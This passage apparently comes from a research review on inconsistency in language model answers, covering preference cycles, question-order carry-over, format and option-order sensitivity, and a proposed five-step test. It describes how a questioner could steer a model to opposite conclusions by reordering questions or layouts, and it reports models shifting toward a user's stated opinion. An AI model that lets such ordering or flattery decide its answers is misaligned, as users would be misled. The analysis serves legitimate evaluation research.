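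The last row of the table at first seems to count against the majority-mirroring explanation, because most of the sets did not fit the pattern of several rankings. If everyone in a public has a consistent ranking, a model whose probabilities matched the public's shares would fit that pattern, even where its majority answers formed a cycle.

However, a model that exaggerates majorities would also fail. In a Condorcet cycle among three equal blocs, the winning shares of 2/3 add up to 2, the most that any mixture of consistent rankings allows. If the model turned each share into a probability of 4/5, the sum would be 2.4, which exceeds that limit. The low score of 13 out of 60 is therefore evidence against a model that reproduces the public's shares exactly, but not against one that exaggerates majorities.

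Wasson and colleagues also averaged each model's probabilities over its 12 sets. The averages fitted a single ranking for four of the five models, and the four rankings were nearly the same, with physical harm as the worst violation and disloyalty as the least bad. But for GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking did not match the ranking in any individual set. Averaging a model's answers can therefore hide cycles that a user would encounter.

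Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) tested the idea of several competing rankings more directly in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*. They repeatedly asked seven openly available models to compare every pair among 50 jokes, 50 people in moral dilemmas about a runaway car, 50 American cities and 50 radioactive isotopes, varying the wording, the order and the labels of the options. Under their strict test for a single noisy ranking, a model that chooses x over y 60% of the time and y over z 80% of the time should choose x over z at least 80% of the time. A figure of 70% would fail, although the choices wouldn't form a cycle and would give a user nothing to exploit.

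In nearly every case, the answers violated this rule more than a single noisy ranking could explain, even when the wording and order stayed the same. Some violations were real cycles. When asked whom to sacrifice, GPT-OSS 20B chose a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete.

Chawla and colleagues then fitted a statistical model that picks one of several rankings at random for each comparison and may also answer by chance. It often predicted held-out comparisons better than a model with one ranking, especially for the moral dilemmas and the isotopes. They call this a "parliament of thoughts" and suggest that it comes from training on text by millions of people with incompatible values. The majority-mirroring model rests on similar reasoning.

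Their results on factual questions suggest another source. Denver is the 19th largest city in the United States. For DeepSeek-R1 14B, two of the inferred rankings, which together had 41% of the weight, placed it third among the 50 cities, while the ranking with the most weight placed it 41st. No large group of people thinks Denver is nearly as big as New York, so this looks like confusion about one city. Chawla and colleagues say that their method can't fully distinguish several rankings from errors that affect many comparisons at once.

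Not every model had several rankings in every subject. Gemma 4 31B had just one for the moral dilemmas, the cities and the isotopes, but about three for the jokes. A chain of comparisons might therefore work on a model in one subject and fail in another.

Cycles already affect how researchers compare AI systems. They often have one language model judge each system's answers against those of a common baseline system. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* found that the ranking depends on which baseline they choose. Whoever picks the baseline is therefore in the same position as an agenda setter, even without meaning to influence the outcome. The paper recommends comparing every system with every other and fitting a single scale to the results.

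The strongest evidence that models can be transitive comes from choices between gambles. In *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025) had ten versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 make 60,000 choices between pairs of gambles, such as a 7 in 24 chance of $5.00 and an 8 in 24 chance of $4.75. The gambles varied in the prize and the chance of winning it, and psychologists had used the same sets to look for cycles in people. Song and colleagues ran 600 statistical tests and found substantial evidence against transitivity in only 11. In ten of these, the choices didn't fit a random draw from several rankings, and in the other they didn't fit a single ranking at the 50% level.

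All 11 failures came from models with post-training, seven of them from Llama 3 8B Instruct. If cycles came mainly from opinions in the training text, we would expect base models to show them too. But the test may have been too easy for base models. Song and colleagues combined the answers from both orders of each pair, so a model that always chose the first gamble would appear to choose each one half the time, and would pass. Choices between gambles are also unlikely to reveal the conflicting values that divide the public into blocs.

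All these studies used fixed sets of options, whereas McKelvey's agenda setter invents new ones. A model could therefore pass a test with seven moral principles or five gambles and still accept a chain of policies designed to mislead it. Conversely, a cycle among seven options lets a user steer the model to any option in the cycle, but it doesn't show that the user could steer the model anywhere in a larger space.

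Models that reason before they answer may be harder to steer. Wasson and colleagues switched reasoning off because they needed the probability of the first word, and Song and colleagues allowed only one word of output. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) cites work by Tak and others, who found widespread violations of transitivity and related principles, but substantially fewer in models that used more words to reason. Working out how each policy affects everyone might reveal that the sport cut gives two blocs almost nothing and takes a great deal from the third. A model that chose on that basis would no longer be choosing by majority comparison, so McKelvey's theorem would not apply to it.

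## How earlier answers in a conversation change later ones

In September 1997 the polling company Gallup asked Americans whether Bill Clinton was honest and trustworthy, and whether his vice-president, Al Gore, was. Half the respondents heard the question about Clinton first, and the other half heard the one about Gore first. Kang (2026), in *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality*, gives the results:

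| | Yes for Clinton | Yes for Gore |
|---|---|---|
| Clinton first | 50% | 60% |
| Gore first | 57% | 68% |

Each man's rating moved towards the other's when his question came second, narrowing the gap between Clinton and Gore from 18 points to 3. In both orders, about 22% of respondents trusted one man but not the other. It follows that 44% trusted both when Clinton came first and 51% did when Gore came first, so the order mainly changed whether people trusted both men or neither.

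List's theorem on path dependence assumes a different kind of influence. Under the priority-to-the-past rule, an earlier answer matters only if it settles the later question. Whether Clinton is honest doesn't settle whether Gore is, so respondents who followed the rule would have given the same answers in either order. The poll suggests *carry-over*. In a language model, carry-over is the effect of one answer on the answer to a later, different question in the same conversation.

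A shift of this size would rarely change the answer of a majority-mirroring model. Gore had a majority in both orders, so the model would answer that he is honest either way. Only Clinton's rating, which moved from an even split to a majority, could change the model's answer. To steer a model as List's theorem describes, a user needs earlier answers to have a much stronger effect, reversing an answer the model would otherwise give.

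### How one answer affects the next

Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, measured carry-over in 22 openly available models from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Mistral families. The models range from half a billion to about 73 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Armstrong used six yes-or-no questions about each of 120 activities, foods, animals and social groups. The questions about chess included whether it is a sport, a game, physically demanding and mainly a hobby. Pairing each question with each of the other five, in both orders, gives 30 pairs per topic and 3,600 in all.

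Each conversation began with an instruction to answer as a randomly selected adult in a short opinion survey. Then came the first question, a one-word answer that Armstrong had inserted as if the model had given it, and the second question. Armstrong ran every conversation twice, once with "yes" as the inserted answer and once with "no", and compared the *log-odds* of the second answer:

ℓ = log(probability of yes ÷ probability of no)

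κ(q₁, q₂) = ℓ(q₂ after yes to q₁) − ℓ(q₂ after no to q₁).

Armstrong calls κ the *coupling* of the two questions. One of the pairs is "Is chess a sport?" followed by "Is chess mainly a hobby?" Suppose a model calls chess a hobby with probability 60% after saying that it is a sport, and 80% after saying that it isn't (these numbers are invented). The log-odds are 0.41 and 1.39, so κ is the difference, 0.41 − 1.39 = −0.98. A negative κ means that answering yes to the first question makes the model less likely to answer yes to the second.

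A large coupling doesn't always change the answer. The same shift of 2.3 in log-odds can raise the probability of an answer from 50% to 91%, or from 99% to only 99.9%. In two thirds of the pairs that Armstrong used to test the post-trained models, the model was already at least 99% certain of its answer to the second question when asked it alone. The inserted answer changed the chance of a second "yes" by an average of 6 to 22 percentage points in 21 of the 22 models, and by 71 points in the other, the smallest Qwen3 model.

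The direction of the effect varied even more than its size. In the smallest Qwen3 model, the first answer pulled the second the same way in every pair. In another Qwen3 model it did so in only 12%. The share was below half in 15 of the 22 models, and post-training seems to have something to do with this:

| Model | Pairs pulled the same way, base model | Pairs pulled the same way, post-trained version |
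|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 63% | 44% |
| Qwen3 4B | 74% | 52%, and 12% in a later release |
| Mistral 7B | 93% | 48% |

Saying yes to one question can reasonably make someone less likely to say yes to another. Someone who has just called a tomato a fruit, for example, has a reason not to call it a vegetable. But this can hardly explain the 12% figure for Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a later release of Qwen3 4B. Five of the six questions about social groups are favourable: whether most lawyers, say, are honest, trustworthy, competent and respected, and whether they care about the public good. Pairs of favourable questions make up about a sixth of the total. Even if all of the model's positive effects fell on these pairs, some pairs would almost certainly remain in which saying yes to one favourable question made the model less likely to say yes to the other.

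The effect also reversed in the same model when Armstrong changed the *system prompt*, the standing instruction that comes before a conversation and that chatbot users normally don't see. The first answer moved the second in the same direction in 12% of pairs when the model was told to answer as a survey respondent, and in 81% when it was told to answer as a helpful assistant. The logical relations between the questions were the same under both prompts. Armstrong compared these prompts in six models, and in the other five, the same internal components produced much of the effect under both.

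### What the models' internal states show

A language model represents the text it has processed as long lists of numbers, which it updates layer by layer. For each question, Armstrong took the list that results from an answer of yes and subtracted the list that results from an answer of no:

d(q) = h(yes; q) − h(no; q).

This difference is the question's *commitment direction*. Armstrong found that the more similar the directions of two questions about the same thing were, the more answering one tended to shift the answer to the other the same way. The correlation between similarity and this effect ranged from 0.43 to 0.85 across models, for activities, foods, animals and groups that Armstrong had not used to set up the analysis. It was generally higher in larger models. Correlations of 0.27 to 0.68 remained after Armstrong controlled for how similar the questions were and how similar the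 model's states were before it answered, so similar wording doesn't account for the relationship.

Armstrong averaged the commitment directions to get a single direction for each model, then ran the models again while holding their internal states fixed along it. At most 15% of the carry-over remained across all pairs together, and at most 17% remained in any group of pairs on which a model was similarly confident. Holding the states fixed along a random direction left at least 75%.

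This experiment can't establish that carry-over is just a crude bias towards yes or no, with no inference involved. The two versions of each conversation differ only in whether one word is yes or no, and even a model that reasoned perfectly would have to register which it was. Preventing this would block the model's valid inferences along with any other carry-over.

In a more informative test, Armstrong pushed each model's state a fixed distance along the shared direction and recorded how the second answer moved. A question's response in some pairs predicted the coupling in other pairs where it came second, with correlations of 0.17 to 0.71. How strongly the first answer had registered along the direction barely predicted the coupling. Armstrong concludes that which way the effect goes depends mainly on the second question. If the model were inferring the second answer from the first, the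 first question should matter just as much. For example, calling a tomato a fruit counts against calling it a vegetable, but calling it healthy doesn't. The particular combination of questions could also matter, since some of the correlations are low.

Removing carry-over in this way has side effects. Many models depend heavily on their state at the first word of the text. When Armstrong left that state untouched, the procedure made 18 of the 19 post-trained models at most 1.3% worse on a standard measure of how well they predict ordinary text. It also changed the models' answers to questions asked alone. Three models kept the same answer to only 60%, 66% and 78% of these questions, so the direction must also carry part of a model's general tendency to say yes or no. Armstrong doesn't recommend using the procedure in a product without testing it on the task at hand.

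### Order effects in a simulated survey

Armstrong chose the first answers, but the eight models that took Cai and colleagues' affordable-housing survey gave their own. Respondents answered eight questions about a project near their home and eight about one farther away, and the order of the two projects was random. A model had therefore already given eight answers about the first project when it reached the second.

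Cai and colleagues examined how much more home owners' support falls than renters' when a project moves closer. Among the human respondents, owners' support fell by 0.285 points more than renters' on a four-point scale. Qwen 2.5 14B came closest, with a difference of 0.242. But that figure is an average over the two question orders, and the order shifted it by 0.367. The difference was therefore about 0.06 when the near project came first and about 0.43 when the far one did, neither of which is close to the human figure.

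The order of the projects also shifted this comparison by 0.367 in Llama 3.1 8B, 0.163 in Mistral 7B and 0.100 in Gemma 3 12B. The human shift was 0.036, which could easily be due to chance. Cai and colleagues didn't test whether the models were more sensitive to order than people, and the human estimate is too imprecise to rule out a shift of 0.2.

The clearest case is Qwen 2.5 7B. On average, it supported the nearer project only 0.03 points more than the farther one, but the order of the questions changed that difference by 0.90 points. These figures imply that it supported the nearer project about 0.48 points more in one order and about 0.42 points less in the other. The order alone determined which project it preferred, although an answer about one project doesn't logically settle whether to support the other.

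Questions about other matters can also change later answers. Cai and colleagues asked ten questions from the original survey and eight true-or-false questions about affordable housing before the main ones. In Qwen 2.5 14B, this moved the overall effect of distance on support by 0.29 points.

### A test that people pass

Order changed the Clinton and Gore ratings, but the share of people who gave different answers about the two men was almost the same in both orders, at 22.1% and 22.5%. Psychologists call this regularity the *QQ equality*, short for "quantum question", because they derived it from a model of judgement that borrows the mathematics of quantum measurement. If A and B are two questions, it says that

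q = [P(yes, no) + P(no, yes)] with A first − [P(yes, no) + P(no, yes)] with B first = 0.

Under the quantum question (QQ) equality, the share of people who give different answers to two yes-or-no questions is the same whichever question comes first. Wang and others, cited by Kang, found that the equality holds closely in 72 datasets, most of them from national surveys. This doesn't show that there is anything quantum about the mind, because Kang proves that people would also satisfy the equality if they repeated their first answer with some fixed probability and otherwise answered the second question afresh.

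The equality is a useful check on the priority-to-the-past rule because an agent that follows the rule always satisfies it. If the agent's dispositions on two questions are compatible, it gives the same two answers in either order. If they are incompatible, it reverses whichever answer comes second, and there are two cases. An agent disposed to accept two claims that can't both be true says yes to whichever comes first and no to the other, so its answers differ in both orders. An agent disposed to accept one claim and reject another that follows from it says yes to both if the claim it accepts comes first and no to both otherwise, so its answers match in both orders. In all these cases, the share of differing answers is the same in both orders. The equality also holds on average for an agent whose dispositions vary between conversations, as long as that variation doesn't depend on the order.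 An agent that violates the equality therefore isn't following the rule, although an agent can satisfy the equality without following it.

Kang applied the test to Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, the model whose carry-over reversed when Armstrong changed the system prompt. Kang used 18 pairs of questions, of which ten came from old opinion surveys, three came from those surveys with the names changed, and five were new. Kang asked the first question and recorded the probability of each answer, then inserted each possible answer as if the model had given it and recorded the probability of each answer to the second question. Multiplying the two probabilities gives the probability of each combination of answers. Kang then repeated the procedure with the questions in the opposite order.

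With a tolerance of 0.02 either way, the model violated the equality on 13 of the 18 pairs, so it can't have been following the priority-to-the-past rule on those pairs, at least. The order effects are also evidence against the rule. In 14 pairs, the order changed the two probabilities of a "yes" (or of the first option, if the question wasn't yes-or-no) by a combined 30 percentage points or more. The rule predicts no change for pairs with no logical connection, and many of the pairs, like the one about Clinton and Gore, have none.

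### Why these are not distributions of opinion

The model's probabilities don't represent shares of people, as poll percentages do, so a move from 50% to 57% doesn't mean that about seven more people in every hundred say yes. Kang called a pair of questions *saturated* if the model gave one answer a probability above 99% at more than half of the points where Kang measured it. Of the 18 pairs, 17 were saturated. Telling the model to answer as an average adult American from the year of the survey made little difference, since seven of the eight pairs tested this way were still saturated. On one of them, the model's two answers almost always agreed in one question order and almost always differed in the other.

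When answers are this close to certain, an order effect usually means that the model has switched from one fixed answer to another, not that part of a simulated public has changed its mind. The size of the effect also can't show whether opinion on the question was divided, because a model that always gives the majority answer looks equally certain whether the majority is 51% or 99%.

The labels on the answers make the results even harder to interpret. For 13 of the pairs, the model had to reply with the letter A or B, and Kang tried both ways of assigning the letters to the answers. On four pairs, the model satisfied the equality with one assignment but not the other. One of these pairs asked whether Tony Blair and Gordon Brown were honest and trustworthy. The order of the questions changed the two probabilities of a "yes" by a combined 156 percentage points, out of a possible 200, with one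 assignment of letters, and by only 5 with the other.

Kang averaged over the two assignments, which weights them equally but can produce figures that look like public opinion and aren't. If a model always answers yes when A stands for yes, and always answers no when B does, the average is 50%. A reader might take this for an evenly divided public, although the model's answers were not divided under either assignment. On what appears to be the Clinton and Gore pair, q averaged +0.18, which is far from its value under either assignment (−0.56 and +0.92).

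Satisfying the equality can be misleading, as one pair of questions that passed shows. The model answered no to both questions in one order, but yes to both 39% of the time in the other. The priority-to-the-past rule would produce this pattern if a yes to one question required a yes to the other. But most of the effect came from one assignment of letters to answers, which shouldn't matter if the model was inferring one answer from the other.

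Kang studied only one small model, and the results might not hold for others. At least near-certainty is common, since Armstrong also found it in two thirds of the test pairs across 19 post-trained models.

### When a model stands by its answer

The priority-to-the-past rule also requires a model to keep its earlier answers. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, tested this by asking the same question twice. In the main experiment, Google's Gemma 3 12B had to choose between two possible latitudes for a city. It was then shown an answer from another language model, along with that model's supposed accuracy, and could change its own answer. The other model didn't exist, so the researchers could choose whether its answer matched Gemma's. The conversation sometimes still showed Gemma's first answer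 and sometimes showed "xx" instead.

A model is more likely to repeat an earlier answer when it can see it. Gemma changed its answer 13.1% of the time when its first answer was visible and 32.5% of the time when it was hidden. It never changed its answer when the first answer was visible and there was no advice. It changed its answer in response to disagreement 39% of the time when it could see its first answer and 85% of the time when it couldn't.

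Copying alone doesn't explain this. In another task, where the model had to pick the even number from a pair, Kumaran and colleagues replaced its correct answer with the wrong one. The model abandoned the wrong answer 74.5% of the time, averaged over the different kinds of advice, but changed a correct one only 8.8% of the time. A model can therefore reject an answer that appears to be its own when the answer is plainly wrong. Whether phones harm learning is much less clear-cut, so a model may be more likely to keep its earlier answer to that question.

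The models also gave too much weight to disagreement. Suppose a model is 80% sure of its answer, and a source that is right 70% of the time disagrees. By Bayes' rule, the model's confidence should fall to

(0.8 × 0.3) ÷ (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 63%.

When its first answer was hidden, Gemma's confidence fell on average about 2.6 times as much as this rule requires. In the example, its confidence would fall from 80% to about 37%, and it would switch. Advice that is right half the time is no better than guessing between two options, but Gemma still switched more often than not after receiving it, unless it was at least 77% confident. When its first answer was visible, Gemma still gave disagreement twice as much weight as it should have, after Kumaran and colleagues accounted for the extra confidence that came from seeing the answer.

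Gemma 3 27B and OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview also kept their earlier answers more often when those answers were visible. Since o1-preview reasons at length before it answers, reasoning doesn't necessarily remove the tendency.

All this is consistent with half of what List's theorem requires. Suppose a user has led a model to accept both premises of the phone ban. The model will probably stand by either answer if the user asks again. But the next question is about the ban itself, which the model is disposed to reject. This disposition may act like an opposing voice and make the model take back an earlier answer, or the model may reject the ban and leave the contradiction in place. Asking the same question twice can't show which will happen.

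### Carry-over is not implication

In the phone example, once a model has accepted the connecting rule, the priority-to-the-past rule predicts that a yes to only one premise won't affect its answer about the ban, while a yes to both will determine that answer. A yes to the question about school uniforms should never affect it.

Armstrong measured what looks like a quite different effect, in which one answer shifts the next, usually without settling it. This can happen even when neither answer implies the other. Because Armstrong's conversations contained only one earlier answer, they couldn't have shown a model combining two premises. Cai and colleagues' survey and Kang's pairs weren't designed to test this either. A direct test would ask a model about both premises, the connecting rule and the conclusion in every order, let it give its own answers, and check whether its answer about the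 conclusion changes only when its earlier answers require it.

Carry-over could still produce the result that the theorem predicts, even if the model has drawn no inference. If a model supports the ban with probability one third when asked about it alone, the log-odds of support are −0.69. Two earlier yes answers that together raise the log-odds by more than 0.69 make support the more likely answer. If the yes answers lower the log-odds instead, the same series of questions makes support less likely. A model that starts out 99% certain that the school shouldn't ban phones would need an increase of about 4.6.

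It is uncertain how far this applies to the best current systems, because the four studies cover open models of up to 73 billion parameters, GPT-4o and o1-preview, all well behind the leading models of 2026. Size alone doesn't seem to remove carry-over. In Armstrong's experiment, the average change in the probability of a second "yes" fell from 17 points in Llama 3.1 8B to 6 in the 70B version, but it was 12 points in both Qwen2.5 14B and 72B.

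Reasoning before answering may also change a model's answer, because the model's explanation becomes part of the earlier text. Cai and colleagues asked three models to explain their choices before making them. Between 21% and 35% of the choices differed from those the models made without an explanation.

### What a user can predict

If models followed List's rule, a user who knew a model's dispositions could work out from logic alone which answers each question order would produce. Carry-over makes such calculations unreliable. Its direction depends on the model and the system prompt, and the answer labels can also change the result. A user with full access to an open model could estimate commitment directions and make a reasonable guess, but someone using a commercial chatbot can't.

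A user can still find an order that works by trying each one in a new conversation. This is easier when the answers are nearly certain, because an order that works once should usually work again. But the user can't assume it will work on another product, or on the same product after an update. Qwen3 4B pulled the next answer the same way in 52% of pairs in one release, but in only 12% in a later release built on the same base model.

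## Telling conflicting opinions apart from sensitivity to format

A language model may answer yes to P and Q but no to R because it learned from conflicting opinions, or because "no" was listed last. *Format sensitivity* is a change in answer caused by wording, labels or the order of options when the content stays the same. In a single conversation, it can look just like a conflict between majority opinions, but List's theorem on path dependence doesn't cover it.

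### How layout and wording change answers

*The Generation Gap* (2024) found that eight versions of a prompt produced inconsistent answers to 56.3% of the questions from the World Values Survey. Most of the differences were small. On 95.5% of the questions, more than half of the answers fell on one option or the options next to it.

In *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses* (2025), Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier changed each of 62 questions from the same survey in ten ways, such as reversing the options, paraphrasing the question or adding typing errors. They asked each version 25 times. The paper covers nine models and 167,400 simulated interviews, but Kang cites 18 models and 334,800 interviews.

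All nine models favoured the last option. Llama 3.1 8B chose the same answer more than 20 times as often when that answer moved from first place to last. Kang reported the same preference in almost all of the 18 models. Larger models were steadier: after a change, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro often gave exactly the same spread of answers to more than half of the questions, while the smallest Llama model did so for fewer than 5%. In eight of the nine models, paraphrasing a question and reversing its options together changed the answers most, so a researcher who changes one thing at a time will underestimate how sensitive the models are.

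Those nine models date from 2024, but later ones have similar trouble with yes-or-no questions. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, found that phrasing a question as yes-or-no changes the answers across models, tasks and languages. Cheung, Maier and Lieder had asked models whether they approved of a course of action and, separately, whether they opposed it. Too often the models said yes to both or no to both.

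Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, studied the causes of yes-no bias in ten recent Claude, GPT and Gemini models, using 20 moral dilemmas and about 1.35 million questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest bias when it answered without reasoning first. With "yes" listed before "no", it answered "no" about 95% of the time, averaged over the "approve" and "oppose" questions. Listing "no" first reduced this to about 75%. The model favored both the word "no" and the last option. These figures are rough because Huang got fewer usable answers from this model than planned.

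GPT-5.6 Luna had a different bias, toward agreeing. Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B, and balanced their order and meaning. Without reasoning, the model still chose the affirmative answer about 71% of the time, where an unbiased model would have chosen it half the time. It tended to agree both that it approved of an action and that it opposed the same action. Reversing the options can't reveal this bias, so a researcher has to ask the question in both directions. Labels other than "yes" and "no" are also needed to tell a preference for agreeing from a preference for the word "yes".

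Reasoning removed most of Sonnet 4.5's bias and roughly halved Luna's preference for agreeing. In Claude Sonnet 4.6, it nearly removed the effect of option order but left a preference for one of the two words.

The order of premises in a prompt is also part of its format. A leading question about the phone ban can mention the harm first or the school's powers first. The argument is the same either way, so conflicting opinions can't explain a change in the model's answer.

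### How stable the newest models are

Some recent results suggest that format now matters much less. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) studied how models respond when a user disagrees with them, and also checked the effect of option order. They gave leading commercial models 240 short accounts, such as one by someone who poured water on a man's open wound to clean it, and asked whether the action was wrong or acceptable. Each model judged each account 21 times with the two options in one order and 12 times with them reversed.

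In 82.7% of the combinations of account and model, all 33 answers were the same. The option listed first gained only 2.1 percentage points on average, whereas in Rupprecht and colleagues' study the last option gained.

GPT-5 mini was much less stable. When it had to restate its answer later in the conversation, the order of the options shifted its yes-or-no answers by up to 23.3 points towards the last option. In free replies, the order shifted them by up to 15.8 points towards the first option. GPT-6 Astra, the newest OpenAI model in the study, showed no order effect in either of the two checks that Huang and Zhang report for it.

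The two studies conflict less than they appear to. Huang found that format matters most when a model is almost undecided, and hardly at all when it strongly favours one side. Most of the 240 accounts, presumably including cleaning a wound, were easy for the models, whereas the dilemmas included assisted dying and whether to sacrifice one person for others. The 82.7% figure therefore doesn't measure how a model would behave on a question it finds hard. Gemini 3 Flash's average bias, for example, was close to zero, but only three of the dilemmas were close calls for it, and Huang's analysis suggests that the average concealed two large biases.

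### Why the cause matters

Averaging over formats should remove a contradiction that comes from format. Suppose a model supports the phone ban with probability a when the supporting option comes last and b when it comes first. Then

- (a + b) / 2 estimates the model's view, and
- a − b measures the pull of the last position.

The table applies this to two imaginary models, using invented numbers. Both models always accept that the school should ban phones if and only if phones harm learning and the school is allowed to act.

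| | Accepts P: phones harm learning | Accepts Q: school may restrict | Accepts R: school should ban | Majority answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1, accepting option first | 65% | 60% | 15% | Yes, yes, no |
| Model 1, accepting option last | 95% | 90% | 45% | Yes, yes, no |
| Model 1, average | 80% | 75% | 30% | Yes, yes, no |
| Model 2, accepting option first | 65% | 60% | 45% | Yes, yes, no |
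| Model 2, accepting option last | 95% | 90% | 75% | Yes, yes, yes |
| Model 2, average | 80% | 75% | 60% | Yes, yes, yes |

Testing only the first layout would show the same contradiction in both models. Option order pulls both models' answers by 30 points on every question. But Model 1 contradicts itself in both layouts and on average, while Model 2's contradiction disappears once the layouts are balanced.

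A user could still get Model 2 to oppose the ban by listing the supporting option first, but couldn't work this out from the model's other answers. The user would have to try different layouts, and the trick might work on any question that is close enough, whether or not it is logically connected to others. With Model 1, the user can work out from List's theorem that P, Q and R can each be reversed and which orders of the questions to try.

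The two problems also need different remedies. A developer could make Model 2 consistent by training it to ignore layout, but after the same training Model 1 would still tend to accept both premises and reject the ban.

Averaging across formats can itself mislead. Suppose a model answers as the first bloc in one format, as the second bloc in another and as the third bloc in a third. Its answers are consistent within each format, but a majority vote across the formats gives yes, yes, no. The researcher has then created a discursive dilemma, with formats in place of people. Averaging can also hide a contradiction, as it hid cycles in Wasson and colleagues' moral comparisons. Researchers therefore need to examine the separate formats as well as the average.

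The average may also be wrong if one version is already at 0% or 100%. Huang and Zhang point out that a bias can't push the result past those limits, so averaging cancels only part of it.

### A test in five steps

To separate the two causes, a researcher could proceed as follows:

1. Ask each question in a new conversation, in a balanced set of formats. Two directions ("Should the school ban phones?" and "Should the school allow phones?"), two option orders and two ways of assigning labels make eight formats. With three wordings of each, there are 24.
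2. Find sets of answers that contradict one another. Keep a set only if the contradiction appears on average and also within most of the separate formats.
3. Use List's theorem to predict which propositions the user can reverse, and choose two orders that should produce opposite answers to each. Record the predictions before going on.
4. Run both orders many times. Let the model give its own answers, and choose the format of each question at random.
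5. Do the same with matched propositions that the model supports to the same degree but whose answers don't conflict.

The first step takes the most work. Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, recommends taking dozens of samples and letting the model reason before it answers. The program described in *QSTN* (2025) can do part of the work by reversing or shuffling questions and options and changing the labels.

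Letting models reply freely is a useful check on sensitivity to format. Huang let the models state their decisions in their own words and had other models classify the replies. Two classifiers from different companies agreed on 99.3% of the replies and never assigned one to opposite sides. The classifications also had a median correlation of 0.87 with the models' numerical ratings of the same actions.

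In the fourth step, the user must not express an opinion. When Huang and Zhang added a sentence in which the user was "fairly confident" of the opposite view, GPT-5 mini changed its answer 38 percentage points more often than without it. An effect of that size could easily hide the effect of question order.

The matching in the fifth step matters because answers to closely divided questions are easier to shift, whatever the cause. If the ban starts with 30% support, the question it is compared with should also start at about 30%.

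### The test on the phone questions

Model 1 passes the second step because its answers to P, Q and R conflict in both layouts. Model 2 fails it, so List's theorem gives no reason to expect that reordering the questions can reverse that model's conclusions.

To make exact predictions, we also need to assume that each model follows the priority-to-the-past rule and that, when its earlier answers don't settle a question, it gives each answer at the average rate in the table, independently of its other answers. If the user asks about P and Q first, each model accepts both in 0.80 × 0.75 = 60% of conversations and must then support the ban. In the other 40%, it must reject the ban.

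If the user asks about Q, then R, then P, there are two ways for Model 1 to accept P. It can accept both Q and R, which commits it to P, or it can reject Q, which commits it to rejecting R but leaves P open:

0.75 × 0.30 + 0.25 × 0.80 = 42.5%.

The same calculation for Model 2 gives 65%. These are the predictions, again from invented numbers:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Supports the ban when asked about it first | 30% | 60% |
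| Supports the ban after P and Q | 60% | 60% |
| Says phones harm learning when asked about it first | 80% | 80% |
| Says phones harm learning after Q and R | 42.5% | 65% |

The order reverses Model 1's usual answers about both the ban and the harm. Model 2 still usually answers that phones do harm, but it becomes less likely to do so, only because its answers vary between conversations.

Suppose the researcher runs Model 1 and support for the ban does rise from 30% to about 60%. This isn't yet enough, because carry-over could produce the same rise. The difference shows when the researcher sorts the conversations by what the model said about the premises:

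| Premises the model accepted | Share of conversations | Support for the ban under the priority-to-the-past rule | Support for the ban under carry-over (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 60% | 100% | 70% |
| One | 35% | 0% | 45% |
| Neither | 5% | 0% | 20% |
| All conversations | 100% | 60% | 59% |

The totals are almost the same, but only the rule makes a single yes useless to someone who wants the ban.

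The matched propositions provide a second check. The researcher might ask whether pupils often lend each other their phones, whether repairs cost too much, and whether the school should lend phones to pupils who have none. Suppose the model accepts these 80%, 75% and 30% of the time when asked about each alone. They concern the same subject as P, Q and R and have the same levels of support, but the first two don't settle the third. If support for the school lending phones stays near 30% when that question comes last, the rise in support for the ban probably depends on the logical connection between P, Q and R. If it also rises to about 60%, the rise for the ban is weak evidence of conflicting opinions.

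A third check, which takes almost no extra work, is to swap P and Q. Support for the ban should be the same after P and Q as after Q and P, so any difference comes from something other than the conflict.

### What would count against the aggregation account

According to the aggregation account, models contradict themselves because they learn the majority view on each question separately. This account would be in doubt if most contradictions disappeared once the formats were balanced. This is possible, since Wasson and colleagues cite work in which correcting for order and label effects left models' apparent traits uniformly distributed, so nothing recognisable as a view remained.

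The five steps can show that a conflict is stable, and even that a user can exploit it, but not that it came from public opinion. A model can be wrong about something in every format, as some of the models that Chawla and colleagues tested seem to have been about the size of Denver. To be evidence that a model echoes public opinion, the contradictions that survive the steps must also occur where the public's own opinions conflict.

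That would require a survey in which the same people answered all the connected questions. Suppose 67% of the public accepts P and 67% accepts Q. The share that accepts both could still be 34% or 60%. The aggregation account predicts that models will contradict themselves if it is 34%, but not if it is 60%. If contradictions were equally common in both cases, that would be strong evidence against the account.

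This comparison assumes that the survey covers roughly the people whose opinions the model learned from, which nobody can be sure of for a commercial model. A cleaner version would train small models on invented authors, as Betz and Richardson did, and vary how many authors accept both premises while keeping the support for each premise fixed.

The fourth step would fail if a model had a stable conflict but gave the same answer about the ban in every order. Such a model would not be following the priority-to-the-past rule, but the aggregation account could still be right about where the conflict came from.

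The following studies each ran part of this test, but none ran all of it. Huang balanced the formats carefully but asked about each dilemma separately. Kang used both question orders and balanced the labels, but many of the pairs were logically unrelated. Wasson and colleagues looked for contradictions between comparisons but didn't put those comparisons into one conversation. Betz and Richardson knew exactly what their authors believed, but they measured each belief on its own and never tried to lead a model to opposite conclusions. We therefore can't tell from their results how many of a large model's contradictions come from conflicting majorities, or how often a user could exploit them by reordering the questions.

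## Ways to keep the questioner from deciding the answer

When a model mirrors majority opinion, a user can reverse its conclusion by reordering questions only if the model's initial dispositions conflict and it sticks to its earlier answers. A developer could therefore remove the conflict, either by combining people's opinions differently or by training the model until its answers are consistent. Alternatively, the developer could change how the model handles questions.

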